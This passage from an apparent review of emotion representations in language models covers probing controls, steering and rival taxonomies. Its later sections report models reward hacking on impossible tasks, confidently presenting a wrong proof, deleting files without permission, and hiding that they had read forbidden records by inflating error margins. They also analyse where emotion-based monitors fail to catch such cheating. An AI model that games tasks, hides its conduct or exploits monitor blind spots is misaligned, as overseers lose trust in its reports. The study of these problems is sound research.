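| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Film reviews | 1.50 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Film reviews | 4.17 | 0.57 |

The extra losses on tweets were statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, though the larger model's loss was not significant under a stricter correction. Neither loss on film reviews was significant. Khan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory, partly because they had already looked at the tweets.

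Matching the sizes also means that the test removes only part of the emotional information. The squared length of a change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so reducing it from 4.7 to 0.8 per cent means removing about 40 per cent of the component. In the larger model, the test removes about 20 per cent. The matched losses therefore probably understate how much the models depend on these directions, while the losses from full removal partly reflect the size of the change.

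Even a large loss would not have supported the eight categories, because the task essentially requires valence, and removing the emotion directions removes much of that too. Between 41 and 67 per cent of the squared length of the direction that separates positive from negative texts lies within the span of the emotion directions. Khan and colleagues say that their results don't establish a specifically emotional mechanism.

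Random directions are also a weak control, because activations are spread unevenly and a random direction mostly points where they vary little. A stronger control would be a direction that separates two topics, such as sport and cooking, matched in size to the emotion vector. The result can also depend on how the vectors are prepared. Khan and colleagues' valence direction steered the models more than any of 50 random directions did, but only after they removed a component that dominates neutral text.

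### Holding valence and arousal fixed

A stronger test would compare emotions with the same valence and arousal. When Sun and colleagues asked Llama to rate emotion words from −1 to 1, it gave fear −0.70 for valence and 0.80 for arousal, and anger −0.67 and 0.87. If only these two dimensions matter, steering with fear and steering with anger should have nearly the same effects. If the model also uses the emotion categories, the effects should differ, ideally in a way the researchers predicted beforehand.

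Alternatively, researchers can remove the two dimensions from a vector and steer with the rest. If a and b are perpendicular directions of length one for valence and arousal, then

v_rest = v − (v·a)a − (v·b)b

Suppose the first two numbers in an activation are valence and arousal, and that fear is (−3, 3, 2) and anger is (−3, 3, −2). They share the two-dimensional part (−3, 3, 0), so that part can't make their effects differ. The remainder is (0, 0, 2) for fear and (0, 0, −2) for anger. Researchers would steer separately with the whole vector, the two-dimensional part and the remainder, all scaled to the same length, and use directions unrelated to emotion as controls. If the two-dimensional part reproduces the whole vector's effect on a behaviour and the remainder has no effect, the category name isn't needed to explain that behaviour.

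In Claude, the first two components account for 41 per cent of the variation among the emotion vectors, so removing them would leave a typical vector about three-quarters as long as it was.

No published study seems to have run either version in full. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares fear and anger in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model chose between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $20 for sure or a 40 per cent chance of a larger amount. Without any emotional influence, it nearly always took whichever option was worth more on average.

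Tak and colleagues then induced emotions by prompting and by steering. When the prompt told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and when the prompt told it to act angry, it gambled even at unfavourable odds. This may show only that the model has learned how frightened and angry people are supposed to behave. In one example, its stated reason for avoiding the gamble is that the user wants it to show fear. Steering is a better test because no instruction mentions the emotion. It shifted the choices in the same directions, but the effects were smaller and less reliable.

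Valence alone can't easily explain why the fear and anger vectors had opposite effects on gambling. But Tak and colleagues did not match the two vectors for valence and arousal inside the model or remove those dimensions. The vectors could differ along the model's own valence and arousal axes even though the words "fear" and "anger" have similar ratings.

Another of Tak and colleagues' tasks gave the opposite result. In studies of people, anger reduces the help they would give to welfare recipients and sadness increases it, but steering Qwen3 with the vector for either emotion increased the help. They suggest that their anger vector may mix anger at a person with moral outrage. The result would also make sense if both vectors worked mainly through the unpleasantness that anger and sadness share.

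The full test has several complications. Because the arousal axis is hard to pin down, some arousal could remain in v_rest. Later layers could also restore the valence that the researchers removed, because what is left may still be linked to the unpleasantness of fear. To check for this, people who don't know which vector was used could rate how pleasant and how activated the steered text is. v_rest may also contain details from the frightening stories, so researchers should check that the effect recurs with vectors from different texts.

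A dimensional theorist could still attribute any remaining difference between fear and anger to dominance. If the researchers removed that dimension too and the difference survived, the case for separate categories would be stronger. A constructionist could accept even that result, because a learned concept of fear could affect what a model writes without fear being a natural kind.

Steering with v_rest would show that a difference between fear and anger can affect the model's output, but not that the model normally relies on it. To test whether it does, researchers could remove the direction that still separates the two emotions after valence and arousal are taken out, then have the model continue stories about frightened and angry characters. If the characters began to behave alike while pleasant and unpleasant stories stayed as distinct as before, the model would have been relying on a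 distinction that valence and arousal don't contain.

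## Comparing rival taxonomies on the same activations

A researcher who removes the direction between fear and anger has already decided that those two emotions are worth separating. Someone with a different taxonomy would remove a different direction from the same activations. To find out which taxonomy suits the model better, researchers have to try several on the same data. Finding a vector doesn't help them choose, because any labelling of the texts produces one.

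If someone sorted Claude's 205,200 stories by whether the first word has an odd or even number of letters, the usual subtraction would give an "odd" vector and an "even" vector. The "afraid" vector is more meaningful only because it has uses that these lack, such as identifying frightening passages in new text.

Even perfect classification means little when the texts are few. To give each text i its correct label yᵢ, a probe has to satisfy one equation per text:

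w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ

The probe has one weight in w for each number in an activation. If there are more weights than texts, the equations almost always have a solution, whatever the labels are. Activations in Gemma 2 27B have 4,608 numbers, so a probe could perfectly separate 4,000 stories that someone had split into two groups by tossing a coin.

The same probe would do no better than chance on new stories. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) includes a check of this kind for 13 language models. Probes that sorted evidence into three classes were right 69 to 91 per cent of the time with the real labels and averaged 33 per cent, the same as guessing, with shuffled labels.

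### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new texts does not rule out memorization if the same items appear in training and in the test. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. A probe that has seen "dog" in the training sentences can label it correctly in a new sentence by remembering the word. Its success then shows that the activations identify the word, but not that they represent grammar.

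To remedy this, Hewitt and Liang used a control task in which they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 grammatical labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
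|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real labels. But the neural network does almost as well on random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

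*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises this one. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same label. Memorising each word's label is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one, so the two tasks aren't quite comparable.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies them to modern language models, and Barez and colleagues recommend them because a probe with low selectivity may have exploited something irrelevant. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran them alongside probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead it to the right answer. They also kept all the activations from each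 question in either the training set or the test set, so that no probe was tested on a question it had been trained on.

Suppose someone shuffles the 171 emotion words into ten random families, so that "afraid", "smug" and "sleepy" belong together. The activations have far more dimensions than there are words, so a probe that can recognise the individual emotions in new stories can usually learn the random families too. High accuracy on ten sensible families therefore doesn't show that the model groups emotions that way. A better test leaves whole words out of training, for example by training the probe on "scared" and "panicked" and testing it on "terrified". The probe can then succeed only if the members of a family have something in common, so its accuracy on random families should fall to chance.

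### When labels and clusters disagree

Suppose a researcher has eight texts, each with an activation of two numbers. The situation determines the first number, which is 3 for texts about work and −1 for texts about family. The emotion determines the second, which is 1 for anger and −1 for fear. The angry texts lie at (3, 1) and (−1, 1), and the frightened texts lie at (3, −1) and (−1, −1), with two texts at each point.

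The average for anger is (1, 1) and the average for fear is (1, −1). Subtracting the overall average, (1, 0), gives v_anger = (0, 1) and v_fear = (0, −1). A probe that uses only the second number classifies every text correctly. But no text lies at either average. An angry text about work is 2 units from the frightened texts about work and 4 units from the angry texts about family.

The average squared distance from the centre is 4 for the first number and 1 for the second, for a total of 5. The situation therefore explains 80 per cent of the variation and the emotion labels explain 20 per cent. The table also includes a meaningless labelling, which puts angry texts about work and frightened texts about family in one group and the remaining texts in another.

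| Labelling | Averages of the two groups | Can a linear probe separate them? | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Yes | 20% |
| Situation | (3, 0) and (−1, 0) | Yes | 80% |
| Meaningless | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | No | 0% |

K-means, a common clustering method, groups texts to minimize the total squared distance between each text and its group's average. With two groups, grouping by situation gives a total of 8 and grouping by emotion gives 32, so k-means groups the texts by situation. Neither result is a mistake, and a similar difference could explain the mismatch that Azari and colleagues found in brain scans.

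The researcher can recover the emotions by subtracting each situation's average before clustering. All the angry texts then lie at (0, 1) and all the frightened ones at (0, −1), so clustering separates them perfectly. But this works only because both emotions are equally common in both situations. If most texts about hospitals expressed fear, subtracting the hospital average would also remove some of the fear.

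### One vector for many kinds of fear

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to treating a consistent vector for each emotion as evidence of distinct emotional states. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, depending on how each appraises it. They also cite brain research in which instances of one emotion differ between people and contexts. If variation is normal in human emotion, a uniform pattern for fear looks to them more like a learned representation of what "fear" means than like an emotional process.

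Sofroniew and colleagues can accept most of this, because they present their vectors as representations of emotion concepts, not as evidence that Claude feels anything. A concept can be fairly uniform even if the things it covers are not. Sofroniew and colleagues do say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on that of emotional people and driven by its emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross think the term requires more, such as a lasting change in what the system attends to. Settling this dispute over what counts as an emotion wouldn't show whether Claude's concepts follow any particular taxonomy.

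The "terrified" vector also responds to context. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the vector more active in Claude's later layers, though the user sounded just as cheerful. The model was evidently responding to the danger and not to frightened language. But this shows only that one direction responds to many situations, not how much else those situations have in common.

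Goldenberg and Gross also concede too much when they take the vectors to be evidence of consistency. An average exists however much the instances vary. Suppose that activations have three numbers, and that anger and fear differ in the second number at work but in the third number at home:

| | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Work | (3, 1, 0) | (3, −1, 0) |
| Family | (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, −1) |

The averages are (1, 0.5, 0.5) for anger and (1, −0.5, −0.5) for fear, so v_anger is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Every angry text scores 0.5 along this vector and every frightened one scores −0.5. The vector therefore looks like a perfect detector of anger in general, even though anger and fear differ only in the second number in texts about work and only in the third in texts about family. A probe trained only on the texts about work would use the second number, which is zero in every text about family, so it couldn't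 tell anger from fear in those texts.

A constructionist would probably expect the fear vector to vary with the topic, and the usual procedure can't detect this. The stories for the Claude study would allow a simple test, because each emotion has 12 stories on each of 100 topics. Researchers could compute a separate fear vector for each topic and measure how closely they agree. They would need to compare this with the agreement between vectors from two halves of one topic's stories, since averages of only a few stories differ by chance.

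### Whether fine categories earn their place

In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) compared three taxonomies on the same activations. They gave seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families 36,308 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, asked which emotion each comment expressed, and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. Each comment had one of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). They also merged these labels into seven groups, based on Ekman's six emotions, and into four classes (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral).

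The researchers then clustered the activations without the labels. In all seven models, two clusters gave the clearest separation, and they largely divided positive comments from negative ones. The researchers needed only 13 to 17 clusters to get close to the best possible match with the 28 labels. Even the best match was poor, between 0.17 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical groups).

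Iyer and colleagues call this "overcompression" because the broad division is the most prominent one, but they found that probes could still recover much of the finer detail. The clusters also reflected some of it. Two comments had a 14 to 18 per cent chance of being in the same cluster if they shared a label, 5 to 6 per cent if they had different labels from one family, and about 3 per cent if they came from different families. Sharing a fine label therefore mattered more than sharing a family, though the effect of family was significantly larger than for random families of the same sizes in every model. Some neighbouring labels overlapped heavily, and fear and nervousness were one of the three most closely mixed pairs in every model.

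The number of clusters is less informative than it seems, because the categories differ so much in size. "Neutral" has 12,823 comments, while "nervousness" has 85 and "grief" has 39. Giving 85 comments their own cluster reduces the k-means error very little, even if the model represents them distinctly, and splitting up the neutral comments reduces it much more. The two smaller taxonomies also just merge categories from the largest, so the three are not really rivals. Comparing them can show how finely the activations divide emotions, but not whether a quite different scheme would have done better.

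*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) compared a probe of a small Llama model's activations with a classifier that used only the words of the texts. The model read people's descriptions of situations, which fell under ten emotions. The probe identified the right emotion in 63.6 per cent of new descriptions, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The classifier, which counted words and gave more weight to unusual ones, was right 54.6 per cent of the time. Using the activations therefore improved accuracy by 9 percentage points over word counts, a much smaller gain than the one over guessing.

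Similar emotions, such as "afraid" and "terrified", were harder to separate than very different ones. This may be partly because some descriptions fit either label. One labeled "afraid" involves meeting a mountain lion at night, and one labeled "terrified" says that a tornado came through the area last week.

To see how fine categories behave in ordinary text, Hollowell extracted the 171 vectors from Gemma, ran the model on 47,274 documents, and recorded the 20 passages that most strongly activated each vector. The 320 entries for sixteen fear words came from only 72 distinct activation peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages, as did "on edge" and "unnerved". Hollowell says the whole fear family acts like a single detector of racing hearts.

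This is good evidence that sixteen vectors don't represent sixteen distinct concepts, but it comes only from the most extreme passages. The "afraid" and "scared" vectors are so similar that the component of one perpendicular to the other is only about 16 per cent of its full length. Any passage that strongly activates one will therefore strongly activate the other, even if that component reflects a real difference in meaning. Hollowell also found that some unpleasant, calm emotions with very similar vectors tended to be active one at a time in running text, which suggests that the model separates some near-synonyms.

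The strongest activation is also an unreliable guide to a vector's meaning. For about half of the vectors, the token with the strongest activation was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". Eight of the ten joy vectors peaked on the same digit, in a placeholder that had replaced a person's name. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so the emotion vectors respond to content. But a researcher who looked only at the peaks could easily misjudge what the vectors represent.

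Hollowell also sorted the vectors into ten clusters, as Sofroniew and colleagues had done. The method, k-means, starts from randomly chosen centres, and different starts gave different families. The average agreement between two runs was 0.69 on a scale corrected for chance, where 1 means identical clusters. Hollowell takes this to mean that about a third of the assignments change, but the scale compares pairs of words, so it does not give the share of words that change cluster. Across 50 runs, Gemma's clusters agreed with Claude's at 0.66 on average. Two runs on one model differed almost as much as the two models did, so differences between the models' lists of families may come only from the random starts.

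The families for joy, anger and fear were the most stable and the most similar to Claude's, while "infatuated", "paranoid", "embarrassed" and "bored" moved between families. This looks like a few distinct kinds with vaguer emotions between them, as a basic-emotion theorist might expect, but the word list may also explain it. Joy, anger and fear have many near-synonyms on the list, which will form tight clusters whichever theory is right, and a lone word such as "disgusted" can't form a family at all.

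The way Hollowell first defined families of emotions made the model seem to deal with them in a fixed order. At each layer, Hollowell measured how strongly each emotion vector promoted its own word over the rest of the model's vocabulary. For most emotions, the word suddenly became much easier to read from the vector at around layer 23 of 46. Some families seemed to reach this point before others, but the layer at which each word became readable had helped define the families, so the order was partly built in. When Hollowell defined the families without that information, the order disappeared.

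The 15-way probe in the Claude study did well on unseen dialogues but picked out little emotion in ordinary documents. Hollowell's vectors did better on a similar check. Each was more active on its own stories than on ordinary text by at least one standard deviation (a measure of how much activity normally varies), and the passages that activated them most were generally emotional. The vectors are therefore usable as detectors of emotion, but this doesn't show that there should be 171 of them.

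### Setting up a fair comparison

These studies suggest how researchers could compare taxonomies without giving any of them an advantage. They would begin by writing down the taxonomies, the texts and the scoring rules before looking at any activations, which would rule out families like the ones that produced Hollowell's false ordering. One possible set has six categories in each taxonomy:

- Ekman's six emotions
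- six regions of the plane formed by valence and arousal
- six appraisals, according to whether the character, another person or chance caused the event, and whether the character can control it
- six topics with no particular emotion, such as work, travel and housing
- six random groups of texts, and six random families of emotion words.

The taxonomies must have the same number of categories, because finer ones explain more variation even when the categories are random. Sorting N items into k random groups explains (k − 1)/(N − 1) of the variation on average. With 171 emotion vectors, ten random groups explain about 5 per cent and 28 explain about 16 per cent. In classification, coarser taxonomies have the advantage because there are fewer wrong answers. Iyer and colleagues found that six of their models scored higher when choosing among four classes than among 28 emotions. But when the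 researchers converted the 28-way answers into the four classes, five of the six models did at least as well as when asked directly, so the higher scores came mostly from the easier question.

Cutting the valence–arousal plane into six regions puts the dimensional account at a disadvantage, because that account has no boundaries between emotions. Researchers should therefore also use people's valence and arousal ratings of each text directly, and compare the taxonomies using equal numbers of directions rather than equal numbers of categories. The differences among the averages of k categories span at most k − 1 dimensions, so two axes are a fair match for three categories, and five axes for six categories.

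Every emotion should occur equally often in every topic, and several people and models should write the texts. People who know nothing about the activations should label each text under all the taxonomies. Researchers should hold out whole topics, authors and emotion words for the test, not just individual texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) follows a similar plan for judgements about people's behaviour. It tests its probes on types of scenario that were absent from training, and its controls include shuffled labels and a classifier given only word fragments.

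Prediction is the first score. The researchers predict each new text's activation from its labels or ratings, in stages:

h ≈ m + (valence)a + (arousal)b + c_e

Here m is the overall average, a and b are the directions for the two ratings, and c_e is a correction for emotion e. If adding c_e makes predictions for new texts more accurate, the category contains information that the two ratings don't. The researchers can then add the topic, followed by a separate correction for each combination of emotion and topic. In the example with two numbers, emotion explains 20 per cent of the variation, the topic explains 80 per cent, and the combinations add nothing. In the example with three numbers, emotion explains 10 per cent, the topic 80 per cent, and the combinations the remaining 10 per cent, which a single vector for each emotion leaves out.

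A taxonomy's rank should also hold across word lists and stories, since the choice of either can shift an arousal axis or remove it. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with different word lists, story authors, models and random seeds. A small lead that appears in every repetition is better evidence than a large lead found once, so they should report whether the taxonomies rank in the same order each time.

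The remaining score is the effect on the model's output. For each taxonomy, researchers remove the directions that separate its categories and measure how the output changes. They compare this with the change from removing equally large components, as Khan and colleagues did with random directions. The task must not favour any taxonomy, as sorting reviews into good and bad favours valence and naming one of six emotions favours a list of six. Researchers could instead have the model continue stories about emotional characters, and ask readers who don't know what was removed to describe how the characters behave.

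### What each account predicts

| Account | Predicting new texts | Moving to new topics | Removing directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic emotions | A few families beat random families and an equal number of axes | The same families work everywhere | Removing anger changes angry characters much more than frightened ones |
| Dimensional | A few axes do as well as the categories, which add little to them | The same axes work everywhere | Removing an axis affects each emotion according to its position on it |
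| Constructionist | Combinations of emotion and topic add a good deal | A fear probe trained on some topics does poorly on others | The effect of removing a fear direction depends on the topic |

Stories that turn gradually from fear into anger would add a useful test. If the two are separate kinds with a sharp boundary, the activations should change abruptly at some point. If emotions differ only in valence and arousal, the activations should hardly change, since fear and anger are similar in both. A steady drift from one to the other would count against both views, though a theorist could explain it by adding dominance as a third dimension.

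The constructionist pattern is the easiest to get by accident, because a fear probe will also fail on new topics if the stories are poor, the layer is wrong or there are too few texts. To count the failure as evidence for constructionism, researchers would need to show that the model still treats the new stories as frightening, for example by continuing them appropriately, and that the combinations of emotion and topic predict texts by new authors. Otherwise, the result is equally consistent with the activations having no emotional organisation worth describing.

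Some outcomes would favour none of the accounts. If word counts predicted the emotion labels as well as the activations did, the experiment would have measured vocabulary. If the random families did as well as Ekman's on words left out of training, the test would be flawed. If topics best predicted the activations, that alone would not count against any theory of emotion, because a model has to represent what a story is about. If the ranking of the taxonomies changed with every new list of words, it would depend more on the lists than on the model.

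The taxonomies might also tie or produce a split result. For example, axes might predict the activations best while removing the categories changes the stories more, or one taxonomy might do best in the early layers and another in the later ones. A model need not use the same scheme for every purpose. From a split result, a researcher could still say which divisions mattered for which task, but not that the model follows Ekman's taxonomy or Russell's.

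## Reasons for and against starting from human categories

Comparing taxonomies fairly would take a lot of work. In the meantime, most researchers start with a list of human emotions, and they have several reasons for doing so.

### Reasons to start with emotion words

After a language model has learned from human writing, developers train it to play an assistant, but they can't specify what this character should do in every situation. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people, much as a method actor imagines what a character thinks and feels. If so, human psychology is a sensible first guess about what drives the assistant's behaviour.

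Some support for this comes from a search that didn't start with emotion words. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a training task in which a bug had left the model without the tool it needed to delete some files, so it emptied them instead. While the model considered this plan, a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

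However, this argument supports starting from human concepts in general, not from any particular list of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that, by the same reasoning, a model probably represents many other psychological and bodily states. A model also has to predict plans, excuses and negotiations. The argument does not favour Ekman's six emotions over Russell's two axes either, since a model could learn either from human text.

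A monitor also has to report something people can act on. If the "desperate" vector is unusually active, an engineer might check whether someone has given the model an impossible task. The engineer can't act on an alert about feature 8,412 until someone works out what the feature represents. Sofroniew and colleagues propose using emotion vectors as an early warning. They think a monitor for desperation might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations. Anthropic has already used signs of negative emotion to find badly framed training tasks. Lindsey says monitoring activations has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

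But the named concept doesn't have to be an emotion. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in a task or its tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a fixed list of concepts. It trains one network to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, although the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

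A shared list also makes studies comparable. Jeong gave every model the same 21 emotions, and van der Ben and colleagues reused the 171 words from the Claude study. But studies that use the same list also share its gaps. If the models all separated two kinds of fear that English has no words for, every study would miss the distinction, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping a common list for comparisons and adding other words and texts to it.

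Finally, a direction can predict behaviour even if its label is a poor account of what it represents. Old barometers have "stormy" and "fair" on the dial. They only measure air pressure, but they still help people forecast the weather. The labels mislead when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, where the pressure is low in any weather. Similarly, the "desperate" vector can predict cheating as long as whatever it responds to keeps occurring alongside cheating.

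The link between emotion and preference can change from one model to another. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the activities the model preferred tended to activate pleasant emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) cites later results from the Mythos system card, where preference correlated more with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) than with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). The change may be due to the models or to how Anthropic tested them. Either way, someone who relied on the earlier result would have expected the wrong pattern in Mythos.

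### What a search by name leaves out

A search that starts from a list of human emotion categories can't find a state missing from that list. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised the best human players. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the program had detected a general pattern that people had never noticed. A list of known Go concepts would not have included it. People can learn some concepts of this kind, since researchers have extracted new ones from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, whereas a language model learns first from human writing, so its treatment of emotion is less likely to involve wholly unfamiliar concepts.

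One reply is that existing words are enough if people use more of them. No emotion word means "hiding a broken rule from someone who might be checking", but the phrase is easy to understand. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may always be possible, but they consider it cumbersome. They also point out that without the word "house", we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin a word after a discovery, but it doesn't help anyone make the discovery. Starting from a list of words makes discovery itself harder, because researchers collect texts only for the words on the list.

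A successful search can also look like support for the theory that supplied the list. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", whose activity matched the sentiment of a standard set of texts reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues warn that the name encourages people to assume the neuron represents what they mean by sentiment. They would write "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that the two concepts probably differ. A defender of emotion lists can reply that the search is sound and only the conclusion is mistaken. Researchers who also test random groupings and rival taxonomies on the same activations can start from Ekman's list without giving it an advantage.

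The lists are also usually in English. *CULEMO* (2025) notes that Tahitian has no direct word for "sadness" and Amharic no exact term for "surprise", although both are among Ekman's six emotions. It also cites a study in which about half of the machine translations from English to Chinese didn't adequately preserve the original emotion.

Defenders of starting from human categories can point to similarities in how models represent emotions across languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for detecting emotion, built separately from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian examples, point in very similar directions, and that a vector from one language also works in another. Reichman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 represents emotions in similar ways across languages. However, *Multilingual Emotion Neurons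 in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites work in which neurons associated with emotion in one language often did not carry over to others.

Testing whether an emotion concept transfers between languages requires the same labels in both. Such tests can show that "anger" carries over from English to Chinese, but not whether a search that started from Chinese emotion words would have divided the emotions the same way.

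### A monitor for desperation

The gaps in a taxonomy matter most when people rely on it for safety. Suppose a company tries to catch reward hacking with an alarm that goes off when the "desperate" vector is unusually active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the vector became more active each time the model failed at an impossible programming task, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once its shortcut had passed the tests. Adding the vector made cheating more common, sometimes with methodical reasoning that showed no sign of emotion. The alarm could therefore catch cheating that someone reading the model's reasoning would miss.

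The Mythos system card contains cases that would be harder to catch. When the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality, "desperate" rose during the failed attempts and fell once the model settled for a trivial special case. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it confidently presented a wrong proof. The alarm would have gone off during the failed attempts, but could well have stopped by the time the model presented the proof. It would still be a useful early warning, but only if someone kept monitoring the model after the alarm stopped.

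Destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, followed the opposite pattern. In an earlier version of the model, positive emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than before a pause to think, and negative ones were less active. Steering with "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering with frustration or paranoia made them less common. A monitor for negative emotions would therefore tend to give its weakest signal when a destructive action was most likely. The company could also monitor the positive states, since English has words for them, but an alarm that went off whenever the model was relaxed would probably be useless.

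No emotion word clearly fits another episode, also from an earlier version. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad and accidentally retrieved the answer. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and reported a wider margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspicious. Features for cheating, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active. "Calculating" might describe this, but that is a way of thinking, not an emotion. Anthropic doesn't report whether the emotion vectors were active, so "desperate" may have been active as well.

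If it wasn't, tests on impossible tasks could make the alarm look much better than it is. Suppose that the company checks 1,000 runs, with these results:

| Type of run | Runs | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating after repeated failures | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Cheating after finding the answer by accident | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Honest | 800 | 40 | 760 |

The alarm catches 112 of the 200 cases of cheating, or 56 per cent, but researchers who tested it only on repeated failures would report that it catches 90 per cent. When the model finds an answer by accident and cheats, the alarm goes off 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as in honest runs, so its silence is no evidence that the model behaved well. If the company fixed every problem the alarm revealed, most of the remaining cheating would be of the kind it can't detect.

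Since no monitor catches everything, a defender of the emotion-based monitor would add a second one. A probe trained on reward hacking itself might well recognise the database episode, but it needs labelled examples, so it could miss forms of cheating unlike those its developers had collected. Its gaps come from a list of misbehaviours, while the first monitor's come from a list of emotions. Running both and investigating the cases that only one flags would expose some of the gaps in each, though not those they share.

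### What the results are for

Researchers may want to predict what a model will do, explain how it does it, or compare it with people. The choice of emotion categories matters much more for some of these purposes than for others.

Prediction depends least on whether the theory of emotion is correct. The taxonomy only has to include something that reliably accompanies the behaviour in the situations where people will use the monitor. The desperation alarm would miss the same cases even if basic-emotion theory were true and desperation were a natural kind, and a vector that mixes several emotions could make an excellent alarm. For prediction, testing the monitor in new situations therefore matters more than settling which theory is right.

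Labels matter more once people act on a prediction. An engineer who sees a vector labeled "desperate" may try to make the model calmer. If the vector tracks whether the model has any legitimate way to finish its task, letting the model report that the task is impossible might be better.

An explanation of a model's computation has to use the distinctions the model itself uses. "Claude cheated because the 'desperate' vector was active" is misleading if the vector combines several things and only some of them, such as a lack of options, affect cheating. It is also wrong if repeated failure activated the vector and separately led to cheating. Steering and ablation can help rule out such mistakes, but only for distinctions that someone has thought to test.

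Comparing models with people demands the most of a taxonomy, because it has to fit both. If people's instances of fear share no uniform pattern, as Goldenberg and Gross argue, there is no single human pattern for a model's fear vector to match. Researchers need less theory to test whether a model and a group of people judge the same stories to be similar, since they only have to give both the same stories and questions. Agreement would be evidence that they judge stories similarly, but not that they have the same emotions.

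### Between the two sides

Peiris considers two rival hypotheses about what Claude's emotion vectors measure. The vectors may represent functional emotions that drive behaviour. Alternatively, the model may represent how severe the constraints of a situation are, how likely someone is to be watching, and whether an action can be undone. Emotion vectors would then work only because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris proposes measuring the vectors during the concealment episodes. If they stay flat while concealment features are strongly active, something important for safety lies outside the emotional part of the activations.

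The proposed test is better than the evidence that Peiris already offers for the second hypothesis. Peiris considers it anomalous that "satisfied" rose when Claude presented a wrong proof, but a student who confidently hands in a wrong answer may be satisfied too. Peiris also writes at one point that steering with desperation changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour. In the original result, however, cheating increased, in some cases with no visible emotion. The two hypotheses may also be closer than they seem. Appraisal theorists derive emotions from judgements such as how much control someone has over a situation, so a taxonomy of situations could be close to theirs.

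Peiris also suggests checking the angles between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. Anthropic did this for a feature representing unsafe code, whose closest emotions were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of only 0.13. But low cosines with individual vectors don't show that a feature lies outside the space they span. A feature spread equally over 100 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.1 with each, yet lies entirely within their span. Researchers would need to measure how much of the feature lies within the span of all 171 vectors and compare that with the share for random directions.

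Researchers could also use named concepts for some tasks and unlabelled searches for others. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that autoencoders have done poorly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained on the model's activations. In another, asking a model to include a concept in its answer worked better than steering with a feature.

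Autoencoders and similar methods have done better when the aim was to find concepts. In one study, a model ended a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and a feature for that word was already active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit", but these methods don't require them to choose concepts in advance.

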